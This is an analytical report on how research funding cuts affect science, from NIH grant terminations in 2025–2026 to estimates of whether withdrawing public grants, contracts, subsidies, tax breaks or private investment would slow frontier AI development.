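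AI Impacts draws on its case studies to suggest other reasons why restrictions persist. Regulators expect blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but little credit if it goes well. Opposition can also prevent the research that might answer it. For example, opponents of geoengineering point out that nobody has shown it to be safe, but also oppose small experiments that could test this. These examples involve social norms and regulation more than lost grants, and AI Impacts calls some of its conclusions very speculative. Still, a funding ban could work similarly by leaving fewer scientists to demonstrate what the research can do.

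The Super Collider fits neither pattern. Congress cancelled it to save money, and a government with more money could later have revived the project. But by then the staff had left and CERN was building its own machine, so reviving it would have meant starting again.

### Programmes that nobody chose for their stories

Statistical studies are a check on these conclusions because they select cases by a rule rather than by how well people remember them. Babina and colleagues used tax and census records to compare the careers of researchers in federal programmes that were suddenly cut with those of researchers in other programmes. After a cut, a researcher's chance of working at a newly founded high-tech company in a given year fell by 0.18 percentage points, which is about 80% of the 0.23% average. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers accounted for most of this fall.

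The cuts also reduced the chance that someone worked at a university by about 30%, but had no significant effect on wages. Most people who left evidently found work that paid about as well, so the field probably lost more from their departure than they did.

All the effects were among researchers who had not won a new award shortly before the cut. A researcher with a fresh grant could wait for the money to return, while one whose grant was about to end had to find another sponsor or let the team go. If grants last five years and expire evenly, about a fifth of them come up for renewal during a one-year cut, and all of them do during a five-year cut. The role of duration is clearer here than in the six historical cases.

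Replacement funding from companies also changed who owned the results. More than 40% of the company-owned patents from these researchers belonged to the company that had funded the research. Random matching would have produced this link only 1.6% of the time.

Babina and colleagues estimate that if their results applied to all American university researchers, a cut of typical size would lead to about 27,000 fewer biomedical publications that year (4% of the national total), 1,000 fewer high-tech start-ups and 2,200 more patents. They warn against taking this extrapolation too literally. One reason for caution is that the cuts they studied hit single programmes, so researchers could apply to neighbouring ones. A cut to every programme at once would send everyone to the same few remaining funders, and the losses could be larger.

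Even a delay in funding can cause a laboratory to lose staff. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied laboratories waiting for NIH to renew a major research grant, and compared staff whose funding lapsed for more than 30 days with staff whose funding did not. In laboratories with only one such grant, an interruption raised the probability that a person was not working in the United States afterwards by 3 percentage points, a 40% increase. About half of these people seem to have left the country permanently. The study found no such effect in laboratories with several grants, which supports the idea that independent sources of money protect a team.

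The effects of a cut outside the laboratory are harder to measure. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used quirks in NIH's peer review rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. They found that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more private-sector patents. This is compatible with the finding by Babina's team that federal cuts increase patenting, because that team counted patents by the researchers who lost money, whereas this study counted patents by companies, which can build on anyone's published work. A cut could therefore lead university scientists to patent more while leaving industry with less new science to use.

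The simulation of an NIH 40% smaller gives a wide range of answers, depending on how close a link between grant and drug one requires. MIT News reports the figures for 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023:

- 51.4% had a patent citing at least one study from the grants that a smaller NIH would have refused.
- 11.7% drew at least a quarter of their patent citations from such studies.
- About 2.5%, or 14 drugs, had a patent that directly acknowledged one of those grants.

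The 51.4% figure is less striking than it looks. Suppose 40% of all NIH-funded papers came from the refused grants, and a patent cites n of these papers at random. The chance that it cites at least one from a refused grant is

1 − 0.6ⁿ

A drug that cites four NIH-funded studies would have an 87% chance of citing at least one from a refused grant. In the data, 59.4% of the drugs cited at least one NIH-funded study, and about 87% of those cited one from a refused grant, so a drug that cited any NIH research was very likely to count as affected. The 11.7% figure is a better guide to how many drugs relied heavily on research from refused grants.

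The study could also understate the loss, because it covers only small-molecule drugs, stops counting grants in 2007, and leaves out research that influenced a drug through an intermediate discovery. Clancy and his co-authors found no evidence that drugs linked to the refused grants were of lower quality than other drugs, so it is doubtful that NIH could have saved the money without harm by refusing its lowest-rated applications.

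### The American terminations of 2025 and 2026

The US government suddenly withdrew research funding in 2025 and later restored most of it. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used public records to study 2,291 grants that NIH terminated between February and August 2025. The grants were worth $5.08 billion, of which researchers had not yet spent $2.45 billion. NIH ended many projects when they were about half finished, so it lost some of the value of the work it had already paid for.

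Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the terminations disproportionately affected early-career researchers and women. Their data include 251 assistant professors, 100 postdoctoral fellows and 279 doctoral students, but also 1,044 full professors. Without the same breakdown for all NIH grants, it is hard to tell whether early-career researchers lost more than their share. They were probably less able to absorb the loss, since they tend to have only one grant. Harvard and the University of California system together held almost half of the terminated grants, so the cuts hit particular institutions at least as hard as particular fields.

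Courts and Congress reversed much of the withdrawal. Scott and Ross, who track the cuts for a public database called Grant Witness, put the unspent money in all disrupted NIH grants, both terminated and frozen, at $7.53 billion in *NIH data updates* (2026). By June 2026, only $530 million of that, or 7%, was in grants still terminated or frozen. The administration had also asked Congress to cut NIH's 2026 budget by 40%. *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans' lung health* reports that Congress passed a small increase instead.

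Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) describes the laboratory of Sean Eddy, a Harvard biologist whose software scientists around the world use to compare DNA and protein sequences. He employed more than a dozen people when NIH ended his grant in 2025, and he has since had to let almost all of them go. Eddy is 60 and thinks the loss set his work back by a decade, which he probably can't recover. His software is still available, so biologists may not notice the damage until they need a new version.

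The number of NIH grants kept falling in the 2026 fiscal year, although the agency again committed its whole budget, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). The size of the 2025 fall depends on the baseline. Grant Witness' *NIH Funding Curves* shows 16,938 new and competitively renewed awards in 2025, 14% below the average for the previous four years. Times Higher Education's *US science budgets have been spared. So why is no one celebrating?* cites an analysis by the journal Nature that found new NIH and NSF grants were about a quarter below the average for the previous ten years.

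NIH's switch to paying for more grants up front accounts for part of the fall in new awards. Suppose an agency has $10 million for new five-year grants that cost $500,000 a year each. It can start 20 grants if it pays one year at a time, but only four if it pays for all five years at once. The agency owes nothing on those four grants in later years, so the number of new awards should recover once the older commitments run out. Until then, applicants face much worse odds for several years.

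*Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* found that medical physicists received about as much NIH money in 2025 as in 2024, but their new and competitively renewed awards fell by 51%. Longer funding for existing projects made up the difference.

Officials dispute how bad the situation is. A government spokesman blamed the 2026 delays on the previous autumn's shutdown and on congressional Democrats, and told reporters that funding was back on schedule. In October NIH (2026) announced a record number of grants for early-career investigators. AAMC found that awards for research training and career development fell in both 2025 and 2026, so the two organisations are presumably counting different grants.

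The cuts have also changed what researchers study. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) searched 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026 for words that the government had reportedly flagged when screening grants, such as "diversity" and "climate crisis". After the list of words became public in early 2025, the share of papers that used them to write about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points among economists at universities that relied heavily on federal money, compared with those at less dependent American universities.

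About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned one of those subjects, so the economists were at least partly changing what they studied, as well as their wording. The change also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal funding, which suggests self-censorship more than lost grants. Rohner and colleagues found no separate fall in the number of papers from the more dependent universities. Their finding of a decline in those subjects is fairly fragile, because the effect was about half as large and not statistically significant when they classified individual economists only by their own university.

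Software engineering may have changed in a similar way. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that publications on diversity suddenly declined after rising for years. NSF had cancelled two grants for GenderMag, a project on making software work equally well for men and women, weeks after approving the project's latest progress report. Some researchers in the field changed their research direction to keep supporting their students.

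Some of the apparent decline in such subjects may reflect relabelling. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) concerns NIH awards that kept their money after the 2025 reviews but dropped out of the government's count of minority health research. A fall in that count would therefore overstate the loss of research.

It is too early to know whether whole fields have slowed, since papers can take years to appear and drugs often take decades. The evidence so far suggests that restoring a budget doesn't bring back the teams that lost their funding. Further cuts are also possible. The Brennan Center notes that the administration's 2027 budget request would reduce NIH's funding by 13% and NSF's by 55%, and says the uncertainty makes long-term research impossible to plan.

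### Fields that left no historians

The six historical cases are a biased sample and probably make funding cuts look more damaging than they usually are, because people remember a cut when it hurts someone who can complain about it. The Super Collider left a half-dug tunnel and thousands of former employees, and Edinburgh's AI researchers wrote memoirs.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Historians study speech recognition and AI partly because both later succeeded, and that success makes the cuts look temporary. If speech recognition had never worked, few people would now care that DARPA stopped funding it in 1976. A field that ended for good may have no later researchers interested in its history, and nobody can say what it would have discovered.

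Much of the record of a funding cut can disappear, as it did with the Mansfield Amendment. Histories of computing often discuss the amendment's effect on AI, although DARPA disqualified none of its own projects. The military services disqualified hundreds, and much of what is known about those projects comes from one government audit. Some of the scientists who worked on them probably found other money, and some probably changed subjects or gave up research.

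Statistical studies reduce this problem but don't remove it. Babina and colleagues studied only temporary cuts, so their results can't show what happens to a field when the government closes a programme permanently.

A better study would start with a complete list of cuts and follow every project on it, including the ones nobody protested. The 1970 audit could have been the start of one, but the auditors stopped within months of the cuts. Grant Witness now has records of thousands of disrupted NIH grants, including those NIH later restored. In ten years, researchers could use them to find out which teams re-formed, which changed subjects and which disappeared.

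## Who pays for frontier AI, and what a cut in public research money would remove

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the research used to build them. Companies now pay for nearly all of this work, whereas the large American AI laboratories of the 1960s depended on military funding. Industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute. Its criteria for "notable" include record performance and heavy citation by other researchers.

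Governments still pay for a good deal of other AI research. The US federal government spent $3.9 billion on it in the 2024 fiscal year and an estimated $4.2 billion in 2025. These totals are sums of figures in the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the annual report of NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research. The 2025 estimate combines $2.4 billion for projects mainly about AI with $1.8 billion for AI work in other subjects, such as robotics and large-scale data analysis. Stanford HAI counted individual awards and found $5.05 billion in AI-related grants in 2024, so the total depends heavily on what one counts as AI.

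Much of this research is far from the frontier. The NIH accounted for 30% of the 2025 total, more than any other agency, and even the Department of Agriculture had $111 million. NSF supplied 21%, and the Defense Department, including DARPA, supplied 20%.

Figures for other governments measure different things. European countries don't publish grant data systematically, so Stanford HAI counted government contracts for AI. These came to about $1.25 billion in 2024, including $454 million in Britain and $207 million in Germany, although some contract values are ceilings on what a government may spend. In China, "guidance funds", which invest public money in companies, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages roughly $8 billion a year, but the money bought stakes in businesses, so the figure is a poor guide to spending on research grants.

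The private sums are much larger. Private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to Quartz's report on the Stanford survey. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend a combined $720–740 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets such as buildings and computers (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

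| Money | Period | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal AI research | Fiscal year 2025, estimate | $4.2 billion | Research |
| European government AI contracts, including Britain's | 2024 | About $1.25 billion | Goods and services |
| Chinese government guidance funds | 2000–2023 | $184 billion in all | Stakes in AI companies |
| Private investment in AI, US | 2025 | $285.9 billion | Whatever the companies need |
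| Capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2026, forecast | $720–740 billion | Mostly data centres and their equipment |
| OpenAI's computing | 2026, plan | About $50 billion | Research, training and serving users |
| Anthropic's revenue | July–September 2026 | $17 billion | Running costs, including research |

### Comparing research with research

Federal spending on AI research equals about 0.6% of the four companies' capital spending. That comparison understates the government's contribution, because research budgets and data-centre construction are different kinds of spending. Many data centres serve paying customers, and some of the companies' capital spending has nothing to do with AI. About a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter was outside its cloud-computing division. Epoch AI estimates that the leading frontier developers together probably used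 less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

A fairer comparison is between federal research spending and what the laboratories spend on research. Nobody publishes that total, so this is a rough estimate. OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 is about three times its computing budget for 2025, so the 2025 budget was about $17 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its computing that year roughly evenly between research and serving users, which puts research at about $8 billion. OpenAI also had about 28% of the combined computing power of the five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI). If the other four spent in proportion to their computing power, the five together spent about $29 billion on research computing in 2025.

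For Anthropic this method gives $5.7 billion, whereas the press reports collected by Epoch AI put the real figure at $4.1 billion, so the estimate may be too high. On the other hand, it leaves out salaries and every smaller company. Using it, the federal share of American AI research in 2025 was

4.2 ÷ (4.2 + 29) = 0.13

or 13%. If all five developers triple their research computing in 2026, as OpenAI's plan implies, and federal spending stays level, the share falls to about 5%.

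These shares are the values of s in the formula for net loss, s × c × (1 − r), where s is the government's share of the field's money, c is the fraction of its funding that the government cuts, and r is the fraction of the cut that others replace. A complete withdrawal makes c equal to 1. The largest recent proposal, the President's 2026 budget request, would have reduced federal AI research from $4.2 billion to $2.8 billion, making c 0.33. The study of American programme cuts by Babina and colleagues suggests that r is a little under 0.4.

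Frontier training needs a separate value of s. The laboratories pay for their own training with revenue and investors' money, so the true value is close to zero. For an upper limit, suppose the Energy Department, which runs some of the government's largest supercomputers, had spent its whole $0.4 billion for core AI research on frontier training. That would equal 1.6% of the $25 billion that OpenAI alone would spend on research computing in 2026.

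| Case | s | c | r | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US AI research in 2025, complete withdrawal | 0.13 | 1 | 0 | 13% |
| All US AI research in 2026, complete withdrawal | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| All US AI research in 2026, the cut in the President's request | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 1% |
| Frontier training in 2026, complete withdrawal | At most 0.016 | 1 | 0 | At most 1.6% |

A 5% loss would be hard to notice in the totals. If private research spending triples in a year, it grows by about 5% every 16 days.

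The result depends on private spending staying high. If the five developers cut their research computing by 90%, the federal share would rise from 5% to about a third. Public research money would then matter a great deal, but only because something else had already slowed frontier AI development.

### Conditions that frontier AI mostly fails

The earlier cases suggested six conditions that make a funding cut more damaging. Frontier AI partly meets one of them and does not meet the other five.

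No public funder dominates frontier AI. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to two of the richest companies in the world. The private funders also depend on one another. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google while running a laboratory that competes with both. Trouble at one company could therefore spread to the others, but it would have to start with customers or investors, because none of these companies depends on research grants.

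Frontier AI companies also earn revenue from their products. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, estimate that the two companies' combined annualized revenue was $30 billion at the start of the year.

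AI laboratories spend heavily on the next model, although sales don't always support research, as machine translation showed. In 2025, Anthropic's expenses were roughly $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research computing. Its revenue was $4.5 billion, so investors covered much of the cost. By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue of $17 billion nearly matched its operating expenses of $17.5 billion.

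Frontier AI runs on chips held by several companies, whereas particle physics in 1993 depended on one unfinished machine. A laboratory with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and its rivals had their own. The closest thing AI has to a single machine is the Taiwanese company that makes almost all of the chips. Losing it would hurt every laboratory, but it is funded by its customers' orders, not by American research grants.

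Frontier AI partly meets the condition of having few laboratories. With only five developers, a serious problem at one would affect a large part of the field. But they compete for the same customers and staff, so the others would probably take over much of its work.

A researcher who loses a grant can also move to a growing industry. Capital spending by the four large technology companies was 84% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

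Finally, other countries would continue developing AI if the United States withdrew its research funding. Quartz reports that American developers released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers released 30. It also reports that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points. According to Stanford HAI, China had 85 AI supercomputers with full or partial state backing by 2025, compared with 41 in North America.

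### Researchers, published work and chips

The best argument that public money still matters is that a company can pay for its own training runs and still rely on universities for people and ideas. The formula includes only this year's spending, so it leaves out that reliance.

The case that a funding cut would slow AI is strongest for the supply of trained people, because federal money pays for much of the university training that industry relies on. In its 2026 budget request, NSF says its AI spending is meant to "grow the next generation of talent". The budget proposed for the same year would have cut federal spending on computing education and workforce programmes from $328 million to $151 million.

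A cut in public research funding would take years to affect frontier AI companies. An American doctorate usually takes five or six years, so if universities admitted fewer doctoral students in 2027, companies would see fewer graduates from about 2032. The leading laboratories would probably be the last to suffer, because they can outbid universities and smaller companies for the remaining graduates. They can also recruit abroad. The United States still attracts more of the top AI researchers than any other country, although Stanford HAI finds that its lead is narrowing quickly and that fewer people are moving in or out.

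A cut could help the laboratories for the first few years by bringing them experienced staff, because AI specialists who leave universities have unusually good prospects in industry. Later, the laboratories might have fewer trained recruits to hire.

Published academic work can take even longer to have an effect. Neural networks, for example, stayed marginal for more than two decades after backpropagation. Cutting basic research today might therefore remove an idea that companies would need in the 2040s. Companies would probably not replace this work, judging by the fall in basic biomedical papers that Babina and colleagues found, although computer science research is often faster and cheaper than biomedical research.

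The leading companies publish less than they used to about how they build their models, increasingly withholding training code, dataset sizes and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). That makes universities more important to the open literature. But American companies can just as easily read papers from China, which now leads the world in both AI publications and citations. If American universities published less, American companies would lose only part of what they read.

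The same budget request would have increased funding for computing electronics research, which covers early work on chips, from $906 million to $1.07 billion and cut every other category of computing research. DARPA would have supplied about 93% of the electronics money. The contribution from NSF, which supports most university science, would have fallen from $102 million to $26 million.

Even a real cut in chip research would have little effect for many years, because new designs and materials can take a decade or more to reach mass production. The laboratories' recent growth in computing power has also come mainly from buying more hardware. OpenAI's computing sites drew 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later, a little over three times as much, while its estimated computing power rose about 4.5 times. The remaining factor of only about 1.4 came from better chips.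 Without any improvement in chips that year, OpenAI could still have tripled its computing power by using more electricity and buying more of the same hardware.

All these delays are long compared with the companies' plans. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, nearly all of it for computing. The first students lost to a 2027 funding cut would not have graduated by then even if the funding had continued.

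By then, AI may be doing much of the work for which companies now hire those students. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", in which models help to build their successors. The company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If the plan succeeds even partly, a shortage of new doctorates in the 2030s will matter much less to frontier AI. If it fails, the laboratories will still need people with unusual ideas, and the loss of university training could constrain them. In either case, reducing the supply of new researchers would do almost nothing to slow AI over the next five years.

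### What a cut would reach first

University groups would feel a cut within months, since they rely on grants to pay students and have no product to sell. The 2026 budget request would have cut NSF's core AI research by 25%, from $549 million to $412 million, and the rest of its computing research by about 70%. Students in those other areas of computing may also end up working on AI, so cuts there could reduce the supply of AI researchers even if the AI budget were protected.

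Congress did not follow the overall plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* reports that all five agencies it reviewed received more for 2026 than the President had requested. The administration proposed cuts again in April 2026. Its 2027 request would cut NSF funding by more than half, to $4 billion, while funding for applied AI at the Energy and Defense Departments would hold steady or rise (Griffin, 2026, *Applied AI and Quantum Funding Holds Firm in FY2027 Amid Science Cuts*).

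A cut in public research money could also reduce independent evaluation of AI models. A company can test its own models or pay someone else to do it, but either way it has an interest in the result. Outside researchers already know less about the leading models than they once did, because the companies disclose less. A university group also needs money for staff and computing, and if it loses its grant, it can't easily ask the company it is evaluating to replace the funding.

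The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has $11 million a year. OpenAI's plan implies that it spends about that much on research computing every four hours. Withdrawing CAISI's funding would save almost nothing and leave the government more dependent on what companies tell it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work, also relies on government funding.

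For now, CAISI's budget is more likely to grow. NIST (2026) has requested $28 million for it in 2027, while NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole would shrink by about 14%. The stated purpose of the increase is to speed up innovation and promote American AI abroad, so it is unclear how much of the money would pay for testing whether models are dangerous.

Federal budgets don't show how much the government spends on AI safety research. NITRD includes "AI security and resilience" in its core AI category but gives no separate total. Companies and charities also pay for safety research, so a federal cut would not end it. The cut would mainly remove work by researchers who can choose their own questions and publish unwelcome findings. Many safety researchers at companies also trained in university groups, so safety research would face the same delayed shortage of researchers as the rest of AI,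 with far less money to compete for recruits.

A general cut to AI research funding would therefore probably slow outside study of frontier models more than it would slow building them. Congress could try to avoid this with a rider that barred grants for frontier training but spared safety research. But federal grants pay for so little frontier training that the rider would withdraw almost no money. To withdraw much money, Congress would have to cut the medical, academic and safety work that makes up most of what the government funds.

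### Policy in the opposite direction

Governments are trying to speed AI up. In its research priorities for the 2027 budget, the White House (2025) puts AI first among the technologies in which it wants American leadership. GovExec (2026) reports that the 2027 request broadly spares AI from the cuts to other science and includes $1.2 billion for AI across the Energy Department, partly for seven AI supercomputers. In early 2025, the administration also revoked the previous President's order on safe AI development and replaced it with one aimed at removing regulatory barriers.

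European governments have also pooled money to buy AI supercomputers, which is largely why the number with state backing in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025. European officials often present these projects as a way to depend less on American and Chinese companies. A government with that aim has a reason to keep paying even if the early results are disappointing.

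## Contracts, tax relief and private investment as other money that could be withdrawn

Research grants are a small part of the money that supports AI companies. Governments also buy from these companies, subsidise chip factories and give data centres tax breaks, while investors pay for whatever sales don't cover. A government that wanted to slow frontier AI by withholding money would have more to withhold if it included these sources as well as grants.

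### What governments buy

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. At its full value, Anthropic's agreement would have brought in $100 million a year, or about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was roughly $200 million every 26 hours.

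The company's government business was larger than this agreement, because agencies and defence contractors also bought Claude through other firms. In March 2026 the company's executives told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars of that year's revenue tied to Defense Department work alone was at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. A loss of $500 million would be less than 1% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

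### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The executives were in court because the government had just tried to end all its business with Anthropic. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

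On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would exclude it as a risk to the military's supply chain, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that relied on them six months to do so. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

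Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the health department stopped using Claude, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about staying. One partner that had been paying the company millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for an FDA contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws against it. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In Washington, an appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, according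 to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree to hear it. Whatever the court decides, the government can stop buying Claude. Lin herself wrote that the Defense Department was free to choose its AI supplier.

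### What happened to Anthropic's sales

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $19 billion by early March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* reports that it then passed $30 billion. By the end of October it was about $81 billion. Growth slowed in the third quarter, to about 45% over three months. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to stronger competing models, customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models, and problems over data retention, and mentions a seasonal dip as another possible cause.

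Anthropic may still have lost a good deal, since it could have grown even faster without the dispute. It says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but it made that claim while suing over the damage, so it had a reason to choose a high figure.

The events of 2026 are also a poor test of Hegseth's wider order, which was in force for only about four weeks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors, and they rent Anthropic much of its hardware. If the government had enforced the order literally, Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power as well as its customers. The government's lawyers retreated from that reading and told the court that contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Such an order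 is closer to a ban than to a funding cut, because it stops other people from spending their own money.

Little of the withdrawn money left frontier AI. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that by June the department had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and promised its forces "a diverse suite of AI capabilities". In the earlier formula, r was low for Anthropic's government sales and close to 1 for the industry's.

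The government wanted AI with fewer restrictions, not slower AI development, and it used its purchasing power against Anthropic, which insisted on keeping two restrictions. Even then, it found the company's technology hard to give up. In April, according to news reports cited in the San Francisco case, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos. To slow the whole field, a government would have to stop buying from every developer at once and do without the tools itself, and it would still remove only a small share of the developers' revenue.

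### Chip factories and tax deductions

Subsidies for chip factories are much larger than the AI contracts. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for building and equipping American plants, along with a tax credit worth 25% of what companies invested in them. In March 2025 President Trump urged Congress to get rid of the law. Congress instead raised the credit to 35% that July, and in August the government turned about $9 billion of grants for Intel into a stake of roughly 10% in the company.

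Withdrawing these subsidies would do little to slow frontier AI for years, because its chips still come almost entirely from Taiwan and a new American plant takes several years to build. It would mainly keep production concentrated in Taiwan for longer, which would make the chip supply more fragile but no smaller.

Federal tax law also lets companies deduct the cost of equipment and American research from their taxable profits immediately, instead of over several years. This sounds like a huge subsidy, but most of the benefit is in the timing. Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers and pays tax at 21%. Deducting the whole cost at once saves it $21 million this year. Deducting it in five equal yearly parts, starting now, saves $4.2 million each year, which comes to the same total. If the company discounts future money at 8% a year, the five savings are worth

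4.2 × (1 + 1/1.08 + 1/1.08² + 1/1.08³ + 1/1.08⁴) ≈ $18.1 million

today. The immediate deduction is therefore worth about $2.9 million, or 3% of the price of the servers. It is worth less to a laboratory that has no taxable profit yet.

Congress has already withdrawn this relief once, without AI in mind. Under a law passed in 2017, companies had to deduct their American research costs over five years, starting in 2022, instead of all at once. The share of equipment costs they could deduct immediately also fell, to 80% in 2023 and 60% in 2024. The AI boom began during this period, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Congress restored the full deductions in 2025. Companies evidently did not need the relief to start building, though they might have spent more with it.

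### State tax breaks for data centres

Around 38 to 40 American states exempt data centres from sales tax on items such as servers, cooling equipment and electricity, according to Robinson in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. Texas gives up more than $1 billion a year this way, and Cobler and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*, expect its exemption to become the most expensive in the country. By July, Texas had audited only 20 of the 138 data centres that had qualified, and six of those 20 were breaking the rules, according to Cobler (2026) in *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*.

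Several states turned against these exemptions in 2026. Arizona's new budget freezes its exemption through 2029 (Priest, 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). Pennsylvania's legislature voted in late June to repeal its five-year-old tax breaks (Corbley, 2026, *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them*). Virginia kept its exemption, also worth about $1 billion, but approved the first statewide tax on data centres' electricity use (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

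Washington State has already ended its tax exemption for replacement servers in data centres, a change the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. Governor Bob Ferguson now proposes to end the last exemption for new data centres, which would raise another $25 million or more. His plan would also make developers pay for the power they use and disclose how much water and energy they consume. He says the plan is meant to protect taxpayers, electricity customers and the environment, and he does not list slowing AI as a goal.

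It is too early to tell from construction figures whether the 2026 repeals stopped any building, because companies plan large data centres well in advance. A repeal in one state is more likely to move projects than stop them, since most other states still offer an exemption. Even a repeal in every state would have a limited effect, because the extra cost can't be much more than the sales tax. Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reports that losing the exemptions could raise the cost of data centres by more than 7%.

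A company with a fixed budget would then build about 6.5% less. But the four largest technology companies' capital spending has recently grown by 84% a year, and at that pace it grows by 7% in about 40 days. A national repeal would therefore delay construction by roughly six weeks if that growth continued. It could matter more if spending were flat or if investors already doubted the returns.

### If investors lost confidence

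Of these sources, only private investment is large enough that its loss alone would slow frontier AI. A fall in investor confidence could affect AI companies much as the loss of grants affected university groups. Something similar happened to companies that sold expert systems in the late 1980s.

A developer's dependence on investors can change quickly. If every investor had refused to pay more in 2025 and nobody had replaced them, Anthropic would have lost 54% of its budget. In the second quarter of 2026 it made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third it had an operating loss of $567 million after spending $5 billion on short-term computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The same refusal in that quarter would have removed about 3% of its budget. A younger developer without sales like Anthropic's in 2026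 would still be as exposed as Anthropic was in 2025.

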